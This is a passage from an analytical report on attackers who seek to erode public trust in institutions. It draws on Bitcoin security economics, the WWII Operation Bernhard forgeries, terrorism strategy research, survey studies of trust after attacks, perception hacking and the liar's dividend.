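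The second describes an attack in which the attacker brings *A* times as much computing power as the honest miners and runs it for the time it takes to add *t* blocks, at a cost of *AtNk*. If the attacker could gain *V*, the system is safe only if *AtNk* > *V*.

Both conditions contain *Nk*, so they combine into a third: *p* > *V*/(*At*). In Budish's main example *At* is about 20, so each block must pay miners at least 5% of what an attacker could gain. Protection against a $1 billion attack would cost $50 million every ten minutes, or about $2.6 trillion a year. The cost rises in proportion to the attacker's potential gain, so protection against a $40 billion attack would take all of the world's GDP.

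Bitcoin survives while paying far less than this. Budish explains that miners use machines that are useless for anything else, so if an attack makes the currency collapse, the attacker's machines lose their value too. The attacker therefore risks the whole price of the equipment, which Budish puts at roughly $12.5 billion for the network, in addition to a few hours of running costs. In the main example, this makes security about 2,500 times cheaper.

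But the protection depends on the currency collapsing, which is what a saboteur wants. For this attacker, *V* includes their gains from the collapse, and the machines are part of what they give up to get them. In an earlier draft of *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2023) called the choice between very expensive security and exposure to sabotage "pick your poison".

The possible gains from sabotage have grown. In 2013 Kroll and colleagues thought it impossible to place a bet against Bitcoin large enough to justify an attack. By April 2024, according to Budish, outstanding futures contracts on the major cryptocurrency exchanges covered about $24 billion of bitcoin. One attacker couldn't hold all of these contracts and might have trouble collecting the winnings, but profiting from such a bet is now a less far-fetched motive for an attack.

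Budish also compares Bitcoin with an ordinary bank. A bank robber has to get past guards and police, and risks prison. Guards cost money at every branch, but one court system can deter robbers across a whole country because most would-be robbers never make an attempt. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of guards, so it needs an enormous number of them.

The comparison helps explain why attackers who are beyond punishment are so expensive to stop. The threat of prison, usually the cheapest part of a bank's security, has no effect on them. When the police arrive, the robbery still gets harder, but it also draws more attention, which helps an attacker who wants publicity.

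Punishing attackers depends on proving what they did as well as being able to reach them. The cryptocurrency Ethereum requires the participants who maintain its record to put down deposits, and it can confiscate the deposits of those who sign contradictory versions. Participants who stall the network by going silent are harder to punish, because their silence looks like an ordinary outage. Ethereum does penalize long silences, but slowly.

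### Selfish and malicious participants

Computer scientists who design networks without a central authority often sort participants by motive. The BAR model sorts them into Byzantine, altruistic and rational types. Byzantine participants may do anything, including harming themselves to hurt others. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when they would gain by cheating, and rational participants follow the rules only when they benefit from doing so.

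The Byzantine type is useful for testing whether a system can survive the worst possible behavior. It is little help in predicting behavior, because it includes both broken machines and saboteurs and gives neither a payoff. Researchers also use the word for ordinary thieves. *Rationality-proof consensus* (2018) lists among its Byzantine attacks a double-spending attack on Bitcoin Gold that may have taken $18.6 million from an exchange. A defender who reads that a system tolerates Byzantine participants still has to ask what those participants might want.

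The "price of malice" measures the damage that malicious participants do to everyone else. It is a system's total losses when some participants are malicious, divided by its total losses when all of them are merely selfish. For example, if selfish drivers lose 1,000 hours a day to traffic, and a few drivers who block junctions on purpose raise this to 1,500, the price of malice is 1.5. It can fall below 1 if the threat leads selfish people to take precautions they would otherwise skip.

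*PREStO* (2019), a framework for comparing blockchain designs, describes a related measure called the griefing factor, which is the loss an attacker causes others divided by the attacker's own loss. A saboteur who loses $100,000 to make others lose $400,000 has a griefing factor of 4. A thief has no reason to care about this number, but an attacker who wants to destroy trust on a fixed budget would look for the target where it is highest. The measure is hard to use outside finance, mainly because someone has to put a price on lost trust.

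*PREStO* also suggests modeling a Goldfinger attacker as someone who gains exactly what everyone else loses, which game theorists call a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, the two sides' gains and losses need not match. For example, a burglar may sell a stolen laptop for $200 when replacing it and its data costs the owner $5,000. Both would be better off if the owner paid the burglar $500 to leave it alone.

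Security games apply these ideas to guards and targets. The defender divides limited protection among several places, and the attacker observes the plan and chooses where to strike. Suppose the vote-counting office has one guard and two possible targets, a storeroom full of laptops and a front door in view of the television cameras. If the office considers only its property, it will guard the storeroom.

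Suppose a distrust-seeker would gain 10 points from breaking an unguarded door and 6 from a guarded one, since an arrest on camera is still news. Attacking the storeroom would gain them at most 2. If the guard is at the storeroom, the attacker goes to the door and gains 10. Moving the guard to the door cuts this to 6. The attacker still prefers the door, so the office has to reduce those 6 points another way, for example by showing on camera that the ballots are safe.

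Once the office counts public trust among its assets, its contest with this attacker is close to zero-sum. There is little room to bargain, because almost anything that satisfies the attacker harms the office. The attacker's gains rarely match the office's losses exactly, however. For example, a state with money in a rival's banks also loses if those banks fail.

### Operation Bernhard

During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes, first to undermine the pound and later to pay its bills. Britain's National Archives describes the original plan, drawing on the interrogation of Alfred Naujocks, the intelligence officer who set up the forgery unit in early 1940. German aircraft would drop huge numbers of forged notes over Britain. People would pick them up and spend them until nobody knew which notes were real, and Hitler would invade during the chaos.

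Naujocks was trying to protect himself when he said this, but his claim has some independent support. In November 1939 a Russian émigré described a very similar plan to the British ambassador in Greece.

Germany never carried out the drop. In 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, revived the forgery to finance intelligence work, and prisoners in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp had to make the notes. According to The National Archives, the German government also used them to buy wartime supplies from neutral countries, especially Sweden and Switzerland.

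Both the original aim and the later one required good forgeries, but the original aim could also make some use of worse ones. The original order demanded copies that even an expert could not tell from real notes. A drop of obvious fakes would have achieved little, because people could have thrown them away and gone on trusting the rest. But when the later unit sorted its output, it kept the best notes for spies and neutral countries and assigned a lower grade to a possible drop over Britain. A bad note could land a spy in prison, but it might still have helped to spread doubt if it turned up in a London shop.

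The original plan needed as many notes as possible to reach ordinary people in Britain, but the later operation used about 50 agents and sub-agents to exchange the notes abroad for real money and goods. British investigators later estimated that the forgers produced notes with a face value of £134.6 million, and that only £10.4 million, or about 8%, went into circulation. Most of that went to Spain and Portugal. Tiley writes in *The Third Reich's Bank of England* that by 1945 up to a third of all British banknotes in existence were forged, but by the investigators' count most of the forgeries never circulated.

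The drop could work only if the British public learned that forged notes were everywhere, whereas the later purchases required that nobody find out. So the man in charge of distribution told even his own agents that the notes came from banks in occupied countries. The secrecy was so thorough that one German intelligence department sold forged notes in Lisbon while another bought them, believing they were real, and gave them to spies bound for Britain.

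The later operation ended up doing some of what the original plan had failed to do. MI5, the British security service, concluded in 1945 that Germany had destroyed confidence in Bank of England notes abroad, and that people in neutral Europe would accept them only at a very large discount. This was a judgment rather than a measurement, and it concerned foreign users, so it doesn't show that people in Britain lost trust in their money.

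Unlike a shopkeeper in Lisbon, the Bank could check a note against ledgers of the serial numbers it had already withdrawn, and the forgers had reused real numbers. The Bank of England dates the first discovery to 1943, when a clerk noticed that a note from a British bank in Morocco had already been paid. Tiley describes an earlier bundle of forged £10 notes that arrived from the British Bank of West Africa in September 1942. On either account, the Bank could tell real notes from forged ones long before most people who handled them could.

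The Bank of England says it responded by withdrawing all notes above £5. The National Archives' historian attributes the withdrawal more to the difficulty of policing currency controls, and says the forgeries led the Bank to rush out a new £5 note with a metallic strip in late 1945. The new note reduced *P* because it gave ordinary people a way to check their money.

In terms of the formula, the original plan had a large *P* and almost no *V*, so Germany wanted a high *q*. The later operation had a large *V*, which exposure threatened. But *P* remained, since Germany was still at war with Britain and gained from any damage to the pound. By exposing the forgeries, Britain made them harder to spend but also spread the doubt the original plan was meant to create.

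### What deters this attacker

Better detection deters an attacker only when punishment is likely enough to outweigh the publicity. Detection is still worthwhile when it doesn't deter, because the public's losses may keep growing while an intruder goes unnoticed. *U* leaves out these losses because it measures only the attacker's payoff. Detection also gives investigators their best chance of identifying the attacker, which is necessary for any punishment.

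A defender who doesn't know whether to expect thieves or distrust-seekers should start with measures that discourage both. Attacks can be made to require more money or effort, and punishment can be made more likely through steps such as extradition agreements or sanctions on a sponsor. Evidence that lets the public quickly check an institution's claims reduces *P*, and though it does little against thieves, it doesn't help them. Loudly announcing every foiled attack is more doubtful, because it warns off thieves but gives distrust-seekers an audience.

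A serious objection is that few real attackers resemble the one with *F* = 0 and money to spend. Kroll and colleagues thought cost alone would keep nearly everyone except governments from attacking Bitcoin. Governments, however, can suffer retaliation. Researchers could not identify a group behind most suspects in the 2025 US cases, and arrests alone crippled Terrorgram. In the worked example, an 18% chance of punishment was enough to make the attack not worthwhile.

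The objection is largely right about expensive attacks. A budget is a stricter limit than the formula implies, because someone with $20,000 can't mount a $100,000 attack, however large the payoff. Some attackers give up large sums, as the Nobitex hackers did when they put stolen money beyond their own reach, but this is weak evidence of how many others could afford to.

The objection is much weaker for cheap attacks, especially false claims. Suppose a hoax about a break-in costs $1,000 and has a 2% chance of reaching a wide audience, which would bring publicity worth $200,000. Its expected value is $3,000 if the attacker faces no punishment, and still $1,000 if the attacker faces a one-in-five chance of a $500,000 punishment when the hoax spreads. The attacker can also try again the next day with a different story.

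Fear of punishment also varies from person to person. Someone who expects to die in the attack, or who wants a trial as a platform, may treat *F* as zero even in a country with excellent police. A defender can allow for this by calculating *U* twice, once with the punishment the law provides and once with none. If the attack is worthwhile only in the second case, the defense depends on the attacker being afraid of punishment, and the attacker profile should include any evidence of that fear.

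## Mapping attacks that make authorities look helpless

In the payoff formula, *P* is the value of publicity to the attacker. For an attacker who wants distrust, that value depends on how the public reacts. A bombing may convince people that the police can't protect them, or it may make them rally behind the police, which is the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Theories of terrorism explain why a group might expect violence to damage trust, and surveys from before and after attacks show how often it does.

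### Five strategies

Kydd and Walter describe five ways in which a weak group can gain from violence. Each tries to change a different belief.

In a campaign of attrition, attackers try to convince a government that keeping a policy or a territory isn't worth the losses. Militants in Cyprus, Palestine and Aden used this strategy against Britain in the last years of its empire. Attrition works best against a government that cares little about the issue, can't easily strike back and tolerates few losses. Kydd and Walter add that a government helps the attackers whenever it spends heavily on useless security measures, because this makes the policy or territory more expensive to keep.

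Intimidation is aimed at the population. A group kills mayors, police officers, prosecutors or people who cooperate with the state to show that it can punish disobedience and that the government can't stop it. In Afghanistan, for example, the Taliban beheaded the principal of a girls' school to deter others from teaching girls.

Provocation means goading the government into a response that harms civilians, so that moderate people turn against the government. Spoiling uses violence to disrupt peace talks by making one side doubt the other side's moderates. In outbidding, rival groups compete for the same supporters, and each group attacks to show that it is more committed than its competitors. The enemy hardly matters in this competition, which may explain why some groups keep attacking when they gain nothing from their opponent.

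| Strategy | Whose beliefs the group wants to change | What it wants them to believe | Responses that Kydd and Walter recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The government's | Holding out costs too much | Concede minor issues, protect likely targets, retaliate narrowly |
| Intimidation | The population's | The government can't protect you | Secure territory one piece at a time, guard exposed officials, strengthen the police |
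| Provocation | Potential supporters' | The government is cruel | Act only against the attackers and their backers |
| Spoiling | The other side's in peace talks | The moderates can't or won't stop the violence | Bring in outside monitors, reduce each side's vulnerability |
| Outbidding | The group's own community's | We are more committed than our rivals | Reward nonviolent groups, or encourage rivals to unite |

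Three of the five strategies work by reducing trust. Intimidation damages the belief that a government is competent, and provocation damages the belief that it means well. Spoiling leaves people unsure whether competence or good intentions are lacking, and it works better against moderates who look strong. According to Kydd and Walter, Hamas's attacks were especially effective after Yasser Arafat's election victory in 1996, because Israelis thought he could stop the violence and was choosing not to. An institution known for competence may face the same problem, since people who think it could have prevented an attack may suspect that it let the attack happen.

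The right response to one strategy can be the wrong response to another. A show of force may reassure villagers who fear rebels, but it may also be what the rebels want if their aim is provocation. Kydd and Walter argue that the United States made this kind of mistake early in the Vietnam War. The Vietcong were intimidating villagers, and American forces answered with search-and-destroy missions, which are meant to wear an enemy down. American forces later switched to clearing and holding areas, which kept the Vietcong away from the people they were threatening. Historians dispute how well this worked.

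One attack can also serve two strategies. Kydd and Walter think the attacks of September 11, 2001 were probably meant both to increase the harm the United States suffered for its policy in the Middle East and to provoke a military response.

### Disorientation, response, legitimacy

*Strategic Terrorism* (Neumann and Smith, 2007) describes a campaign in three stages. In the first, disorientation, violence separates the authorities from the citizens until the government looks impotent. In the second, the government responds in a way that helps the insurgents. In the third, the insurgents use the emotional effect of the violence to put forward their political message and gain legitimacy.

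The third stage matters only to attackers who want to govern or lead a movement. A revolutionary group that completes the first two stages but fails at the third has destroyed people's trust in the government without winning any for itself. An accelerationist might count that as a complete success. Because this attacker needs only the first two stages, fewer things have to go right.

Neumann and Smith also point out that the strategy assumes a much stronger opponent will hold back, so it fails against one who cares only about military power and is willing to use all of it. Kydd and Walter similarly argue that provocation needs a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government prepared to commit genocide would destroy the people whom the attackers hope to win over, while one firmly bound by law can't be provoked into indiscriminate violence. Extreme force is still no model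 for a defender, because a government that massacres its citizens doesn't deserve their trust.

### How a reaction does the damage

Provocation depends on a chain of decisions, most of which the attacker doesn't make:

1. The attacker does something shocking enough that people demand action.
2. Leaders choose a response that the public can see.
3. The response harms people who had nothing to do with the attack.
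4. Those people, and others who identify with them, conclude that the authorities don't care about them.
5. Some of them stop cooperating with the authorities, and a few join or support the attackers.

Good evidence supports the first step. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. Exposure to terrorism, or worry about it, correlated with more support for strict security policies at the expense of civil liberties (r = 0.164, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Attacks at London Bridge in 2017 and 2019 had a similar effect. Both happened during election campaigns, when thousands of people a day were using a website that matched their views to the parties'. Users in the three days after each attack supported restrictive security and immigration policies more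 than users in the three days before.

Infiltrating a cell or sharing intelligence with another country may be the most precise way to stop the next attack, but the public sees little of this work. Kydd and Walter cite the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who argues that elected leaders may therefore choose cruder methods to show that they are acting.

The third step usually happens because the government doesn't know who the attackers are. The fourth depends on what people think the government could have done instead. If the government could have found the culprits but punished a whole neighborhood anyway, residents learn how little it values them. For years Spain responded to attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the wider Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even when they didn't approve of the attacks.

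Kydd and Walter's main recent example is the American response to September 11. They cite a 2004 survey in which international trust in the United States had fallen after the invasion of Iraq, and a report that the invasion had helped al-Qaida recruit and raise money. Osama bin Laden boasted that the US government had been easy to provoke, but he had a strong incentive to take credit for the war. Kydd and Walter also note that the Bush administration wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before the attacks. Al-Qaida probably made the invasion easier to justify rather than causing it.

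The chain can break at any step. If leaders can show that quieter methods are working, they have less need for a crackdown. If investigators identify the culprits quickly, the response can be narrow. People who suffer from a heavy response may blame the attackers for provoking it. A heavy response also sometimes destroys the group before any new supporters can help it. For example, if each of the five steps had an independent 60% chance of happening, the whole chain would succeed only about 8% of the time.

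Provocation through hacking can also fail because the public often doesn't know whom to blame. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks to test whether the reports led to calls for military strikes. Exposure to a cyberattack seems to make people want retaliation by making them angry, and they need someone to be angry at. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), based on an experiment with 2,025 Americans, proposes that people support economic, diplomatic or military action only once they are certain enough about who was responsible. An attacker who hides too well may therefore provoke no reaction.

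The reaction doesn't have to be violent. Suppose the vote-counting office responds to its break-in by barring observers from the count. That would punish observers who did nothing wrong and remove the office's best evidence that it counted honestly, which the burglar could not have done alone. For an institution like this one, the provocation entry in a threat model should list the emergency measures staff would be tempted to take and who would suffer from each.

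### Does violence lower trust?

Neumann and Smith's first stage depends on violence making a government look powerless to its citizens. Much of the survey research instead supports a rally effect, a short-term rise in support for leaders and institutions after an attack.

Godefroidt found a small average rally effect. The correlation between terrorism and support for the nation and its leaders was 0.090 across 360 estimates from 72 manuscripts. An effect of that size would move a typical person about five points on a 100-point scale of warmth toward a politician.

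Even this modest average depends heavily on one event. Studies that dealt explicitly with September 11 had an average correlation of 0.224, compared with 0.061 for the rest. Studies from the United States averaged 0.155, those from Israel almost exactly zero, and those from other countries 0.053. The rally studies also showed signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers may have published positive results more often than null ones. Almost half of the studies in the full collection measured fear of terrorism and political attitudes at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which caused the other. For example, people who already trust the government may take its warnings about terrorism more seriously.

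Natural experiments avoid this last problem. About every two years, the European Social Survey interviews people face to face over several months. Occasionally a terrorist attack happens while interviews are under way. If chance determines whether someone was interviewed before or after the attack, the two groups should differ only in their exposure to it, so any difference in trust is probably an effect of the attack.

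Eight deadly jihadist attacks between the survey's early rounds and 2018 fit this design: two each in Israel, Russia and France, and one each in Germany and the Netherlands. Respondents rated their trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians from 0 to 10. Researchers estimated the effect of each attack separately, with and without adjustments for age, gender, income, education and minority status, and then combined the results.

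No average effect differed significantly from zero, whether the comparison covered two weeks after the attack or five. A rise of about 0.14 points in trust in parliament came closest to significance. The estimates for the police and the legal system were zero or slightly negative.

The effects of individual attacks varied widely around the averages, and differences between attacks accounted for 68% to 82% of the variation in the results. After gunmen killed staff of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, trust rose on nearly every measure except the legal system. After a bomb killed 37 people at a Moscow airport in January 2011, trust in the police and the legal system fell. The murder of the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004 raised trust only in parliament.

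Two cases are not enough to explain why Paris and Moscow differed. Russians had lived through many earlier attacks and may have lost patience with the authorities, but Israelis had also lived through many attacks, and a 2003 bombing in Tel Aviv had little effect on any of the measures. Across Western democracies from 2001 to 2019, the effects of Islamist attacks on political attitudes, including rally effects, neither grew nor shrank with the number of earlier attacks, after researchers accounted for differences between studies. There is therefore little evidence that an attacker can eventually turn the public against the government by repeating attacks.

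The null result is good evidence that attacks don't consistently unite or divide the public, so neither defenders nor attackers can count on either effect. It is much weaker evidence that attacks have no effect, because eight cases are few and a rise in one country can cancel a fall in another. None of the eight passed every check on whether the two groups were comparable, although leaving out the weakest cases didn't change the conclusion. The sample also misses some of Europe's worst recent attacks, including those in Paris in November 2015, Nice in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, because no interviews were under way at the time.

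These surveys also can't test provocation. They measure a whole country's trust within weeks, whereas provocation works on a particular community and may take months or years. If a crackdown costs the police the trust of a minority that makes up 5% of the population, the national average will hardly move. The wider literature also rarely studies minorities. In Godefroidt's collection, only 15 of the 326 studies took their participants from minority groups, and only seven came from outside Western countries and Israel.

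### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack may be less likely than a bombing to make people rally behind their government. There may be no known enemy to unite against, and most people don't know how to protect themselves. Incidents are also frequent enough that the authorities can seem to have lost control. Three sets of results test this idea, and they conflict.

In September 2020, hackers encrypted 30 servers at the Düsseldorf University Hospital in Germany and demanded money to unlock them. The hospital had to send a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to another city, and she died soon afterward. Early headlines linked her death to the attack. In *Trust at Risk*, Gomez and Shandler use a survey of 707 Germans after a ransomware attack to examine whether people who live closer to it react more strongly. They expected distance to matter less than it does after a bombing, because a hack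 has no physical center.

For the Düsseldorf survey, researchers questioned people in the surrounding state of North Rhine-Westphalia about three weeks after the attack. They asked which of several events had recently happened in the city. The false options included a library fire and the mayor's resignation. Just over half correctly picked the cyberattack. The researchers then matched people who knew about it with similar people who didn't, which left 595 respondents.

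On a six-point scale, those who knew about the attack were 0.2 points less confident that the government could prevent future cyberattacks. They were also about 0.5 points angrier and felt about 0.16 points more dread about cyberspace. Each extra point of anger was associated with 0.135 points more confidence, while each extra point of dread was associated with 0.37 points less.

Multiplying these figures together gives a gain in confidence of about 0.07 points from anger and a loss of about 0.06 from dread, so the two nearly cancel. Most of the 0.2-point difference must have some other cause. People may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the news, or those who follow the news may already have been more skeptical in ways the matching didn't capture.

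People who knew more details about the attack felt less dread, and their confidence was less affected. Gomez and Shandler therefore advise leaders to release more information after an attack, even though investigators are often still unsure of the facts. The advice is sensible, but the survey supports it only weakly, because calmer people may be more inclined to read about the details.

In an experiment reported in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024) showed simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to 607 people in the United States, 594 in the United Kingdom and 627 in Israel. Trust in the government's ability to protect people didn't fall in any country. It rose in the United States, because the attacks made people angry.

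The result was different for elections. Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, surveyed more than 3,000 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned people to watch realistic but fictional news reports about cyberattacks on election systems, reports about attacks on other infrastructure such as the power grid, or something neutral. Reports of either kind of attack reduced trust in the election. Belief in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by mail.

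Trust fell most among supporters of the losing candidate. Two thirds of Democratic voters became more skeptical of the result. Most Republicans who saw the reports were suspicious too, although they generally accepted that the election had been secure. The figure for Democrats is hard to interpret without the matching figure for Democrats who saw no report of an attack, because losing an election itself reduces trust. Democratic voters' confidence in elections fell by about 16% after the 2024 result without any simulated hacking.

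The three sets of results are easier to reconcile given what each measured. The Düsseldorf survey measured whether people thought the government could stop cyberattacks, and someone who has just heard about a successful one has a reason to doubt it. Matzkin and colleagues asked about protection in general, which covers much more than computers. The election study measured trust in a count that voters can't check themselves, when half the country had a motive to doubt it. People can also see a government as a protector, and may support it more when a threat appears. An election office gets no such benefit, because people rely on it for an accurate result rather than for safety.

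Differences between people probably matter as well. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed the same people just before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. How threatening people found the attack depended on what they already believed about cyberattacks. This suggests that the same incident could frighten one audience and leave another unmoved, and a national average would not show either reaction.

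### What covert attackers have to give up

Showing people a successful attack, as these experiments do, is easier than carrying one out. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that covert subversion, including hacking, forces a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, so the attack will probably be weaker or less predictable. A more damaging attack takes longer to prepare and is more likely to spread to places the attacker didn't intend.

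The hackers in Düsseldorf lost control this way. They hadn't meant to hit a hospital, and when the police told them they had, they handed over the key to unlock the servers and disappeared. They wanted a ransom, so hitting the hospital was a mistake that brought them a police investigation and no money.

A distrust-seeker might have welcomed the same accident. They can tolerate poor control because damage in unexpected places makes the authorities look even more helpless. They can often settle for low intensity too, if a brief failure gets enough attention. Speed may be harder to give up, because doubts about an election matter most in the days around the vote, and access that takes two years to prepare may not be ready in time. Poor control still hurts the attacker when the victims are people whose support they need, or when an obvious outrage gives the public an enemy to rally against.

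A false claim avoids the trade-off. It takes minutes to make and needs no access to anything, but it needs some event to make it believable.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Accidents regularly produce such events. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an employee's mistake at a Florida water plant that news reports treated as a major cyberattack. A strange event at a water plant was enough for people to assume there was an attacker.

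Several accidents close together would give people much more to explain than a single one would. Suppose that in one week a software company, a bank and a government agency all have outages, and a network fault grounds flights across the country. The failures are unrelated, and none was caused by an attack.

An attacker could claim credit for any of these failures with almost no effort. Like the election office after its break-in, the engineers need time to rule out tampering. Until then, an honest spokesperson can say only that there is no evidence of it, which may sound evasive to a stranded passenger. The coincidence would also make the claim more convincing, because four failures in a week look planned, even though large organizations have outages all the time. Researchers use the term "perception hacking" for persuading people in this way that manipulation is widespread.

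The true explanation may also be awkward. Suppose the bank's engineers caused the outage by making a mistake while rushing to fix a security flaw. A rumor that hackers had used the flaw would be false, but close enough to the truth that a flat denial could backfire. An institution in this position does better to explain what broke, how it knows, and which parts it is still checking.

### When this route is credible

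Violence or hacking can plausibly reduce trust when people blame the institution more than the attacker. They are most likely to do so when the institution had promised to prevent that kind of event and when no clear enemy has appeared. A foreign group that bombs a city and claims the attack is more likely to rally support for the government, although the European results show that this is far from certain.

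The attack also requires that people rely on the institution's word. A rumor about the grid won't last long if people can see for themselves that the power is back on, but they can't check a vote count or a vaccine's safety in the same way. The attack is easier still when the audience has a reason to doubt the institution. On election night, millions of supporters of whoever is losing are already willing to listen to a false claim of hacking.

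The attack has to become known while these conditions hold, so a defender can rank dates as well as targets by risk. A ten-minute outage at an election office is a nuisance months before an election but may be a serious incident on the evening of the count.

The most important condition for provocation is whether an attacker can push the institution into harming innocent people. This is easier to assess than the attacker's intentions, because the evidence is in the institution's emergency plans and its response to the last threat. A police force that answered its last three threats with mass searches of one neighborhood should treat provocation as likely, even if it doesn't know who the next attacker will be.

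## Mapping attacks that make true information hard to trust

An attacker can also damage trust without hurting anyone or breaking into anything. Suppose an election office counts every ballot correctly and publishes the result the same night. Voters may still not know whether to believe it if they have seen forged statements, invented experts and rumors about forgeries.

### Democracy as an information system

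In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) try to explain why the same disinformation stabilizes the government in Russia but destabilizes the United States. They treat each country as an information system, much as a security engineer treats a computer network, and ask what its people need to know for the system to work.

A democracy needs common political knowledge, which is what people in a society broadly agree on, such as who holds office and how elections work. It also needs contested political knowledge, which is what they disagree about, such as how high taxes should be. Parties offer different answers to contested questions, and because nobody knows who will win the next election, each party has a reason to persuade voters. But this competition works only if people agree on how candidates win, who the parties are and what each party stands for.

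An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge and expect them to stay, but unlike a democracy, it doesn't need anyone to believe that elections are fair. The government also benefits when people are unsure how much support its opponents have and which of them might join forces. Someone who hates the government but can't tell whether the neighbors do too probably won't protest.

The two systems therefore have opposite weaknesses. An autocracy is in danger when contested knowledge becomes common knowledge. Before the Arab Spring, the Tunisian government required everyone to support it in public, which hid how many people detested it. Facebook helped Tunisians find out, and after one incident led to a protest, they quickly organized mass demonstrations. A democracy is in danger when people start to dispute things they used to agree on, such as who won an election or whether a census is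 accurate. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the full paper behind the article, adds that attackers can "flood" public debate until people lose their shared sense of who the political actors are.

A defender can use this distinction to choose which assets to protect. Voters should go on arguing about which candidate deserved to win, but they need to agree on how many votes each candidate received. Similarly, a drug regulator needs the public to agree on what a vaccine trial found, but not on whether the government should make the vaccine compulsory.

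The model explains a difference between political systems but doesn't measure it. It also does little to address whether people are right to agree. If a census missed a million people, an argument about its accuracy is useful. Farrell and Schneier want defenders to take insiders' attacks on common knowledge as seriously as attacks by foreigners. Insiders can do just as much damage, but a government that follows this advice still needs the test for telling critics from attackers. Autocracies are also vulnerable to doubt, since people who have learned to disbelieve everything may disbelieve the government too.

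### Perception hacking

A perception hacker tries to make manipulation seem widespread by producing a little real evidence, such as a few fake accounts, and then claiming to run a much larger operation. Reporters, officials or alarmed users pass the claim on. If enough people believe it, they begin to doubt an election that nobody tampered with.

In the last hours of the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization known for running fake American accounts, claimed to have thousands of fake accounts that could sway results across the country. The agency set up a website with a countdown to the election, according to the University of Southern California's election security initiative (USC, 2021), which cites a Facebook report. As proof, the agency offered nearly a hundred Instagram accounts that it had recently created. Facebook concluded that the agency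 was trying to look influential rather than running a sophisticated operation.

In 2020, Iranian operators similarly emailed Americans to say that they had hacked the election, using publicly available voter registration data to make the claim believable. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* reports Facebook's explanation that attackers exploit the public's expectation of interference because platforms and governments have become better at catching secret networks. This fits the payoff formula, because an attacker who expects to be caught anyway may as well use the publicity. The explanation also suits Facebook, which would like people to believe that its detection works.

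There is little evidence about how much either claim lowered trust. Fictional news reports of cyberattacks did reduce trust in the 2024 US election, but a realistic news report is probably much more convincing than a boast on a propagandist's website.

Officials can easily make a perception hack worse, for example by announcing that Russia is interfering in the election, which confirms the attacker's story. If they instead say that someone in Russia created about a hundred Instagram accounts and is exaggerating what they can do, voters can judge the threat for themselves. In 2020 FBI director Christopher Wray told Americans to be confident that their votes counted and to treat early, unverified claims with skepticism. The advice was sensible but would mainly reassure people who already trusted the FBI. An election office can reach voters who are more skeptical by showing them how it checks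 the count.

### The liar's dividend

Once people expect fakes, anyone facing real evidence can claim it is fake too. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the benefit of this claim the "liar's dividend". It requires genuine evidence of wrongdoing, a denial that calls the evidence fake, and an audience that can't check or doesn't want to.

In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. A statement like this can be true of a few photos and still mislead people about the rest. That year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real.

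*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about one of four real scandals involving US politicians, from text (11,820 people) or video (3,467). Some then saw a response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake news or a deepfake (a realistic image, recording or video made with AI). One version emphasized how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents and encouraged supporters to rally around the politician.

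Both versions increased support for the politician when the scandal appeared in text, including among people from the other party. They worked better than an apology or silence, and at least as well as a simple denial. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents worked in one of the two video studies. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gains.

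The false claims didn't consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, and they generally didn't reduce trust in the media. Some supporters may have welcomed an excuse to stay loyal without changing their minds about what happened. The tactic therefore looks more useful to a politician who wants to survive a scandal than to someone who wants to destroy trust in journalism. But each participant saw only one exchange, so the experiments didn't test the effect of hearing for years that every embarrassing story is fake.

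The results for video may also be out of date. AI video has become cheaper and more realistic since Schiff and colleagues published their paper, so people may now find it easier to believe that a real recording is fake.

Attackers can also claim that an institution's real recordings are fake. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful military coup. The allegation cast doubt on whether the country had a functioning head of state, which is the kind of fact that Farrell and Schneier call common knowledge. To prepare for such claims, an institution can keep original recordings and arrange for outside experts to examine them.

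### Flooding the people who check

Fact-checkers, software maintainers and government clerks can check only so much in a day. An attacker can use up their time by sending them plausible material that takes longer to check than to produce, which delays genuine cases.

Suppose a fact-checking desk can examine 20 claims a day and receives 15 genuine requests, plus 60 fake ones from an attacker. If the desk can't tell them apart and chooses at random, it will reach only about four of the genuine requests. But if one person can dismiss each fake in five minutes, they can clear all 60 in five hours. A fast way to sort requests may therefore protect the desk better than a few extra fact-checkers.

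Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, sends fabricated stories to fact-checkers and newsrooms and asks them to investigate. The operators can benefit both from the time fact-checkers lose and from published corrections, which may spread the fake to people who would never have seen it. We can tell from the requests that the operators wanted fact-checkers' attention, but not how many genuine checks the newsrooms abandoned.

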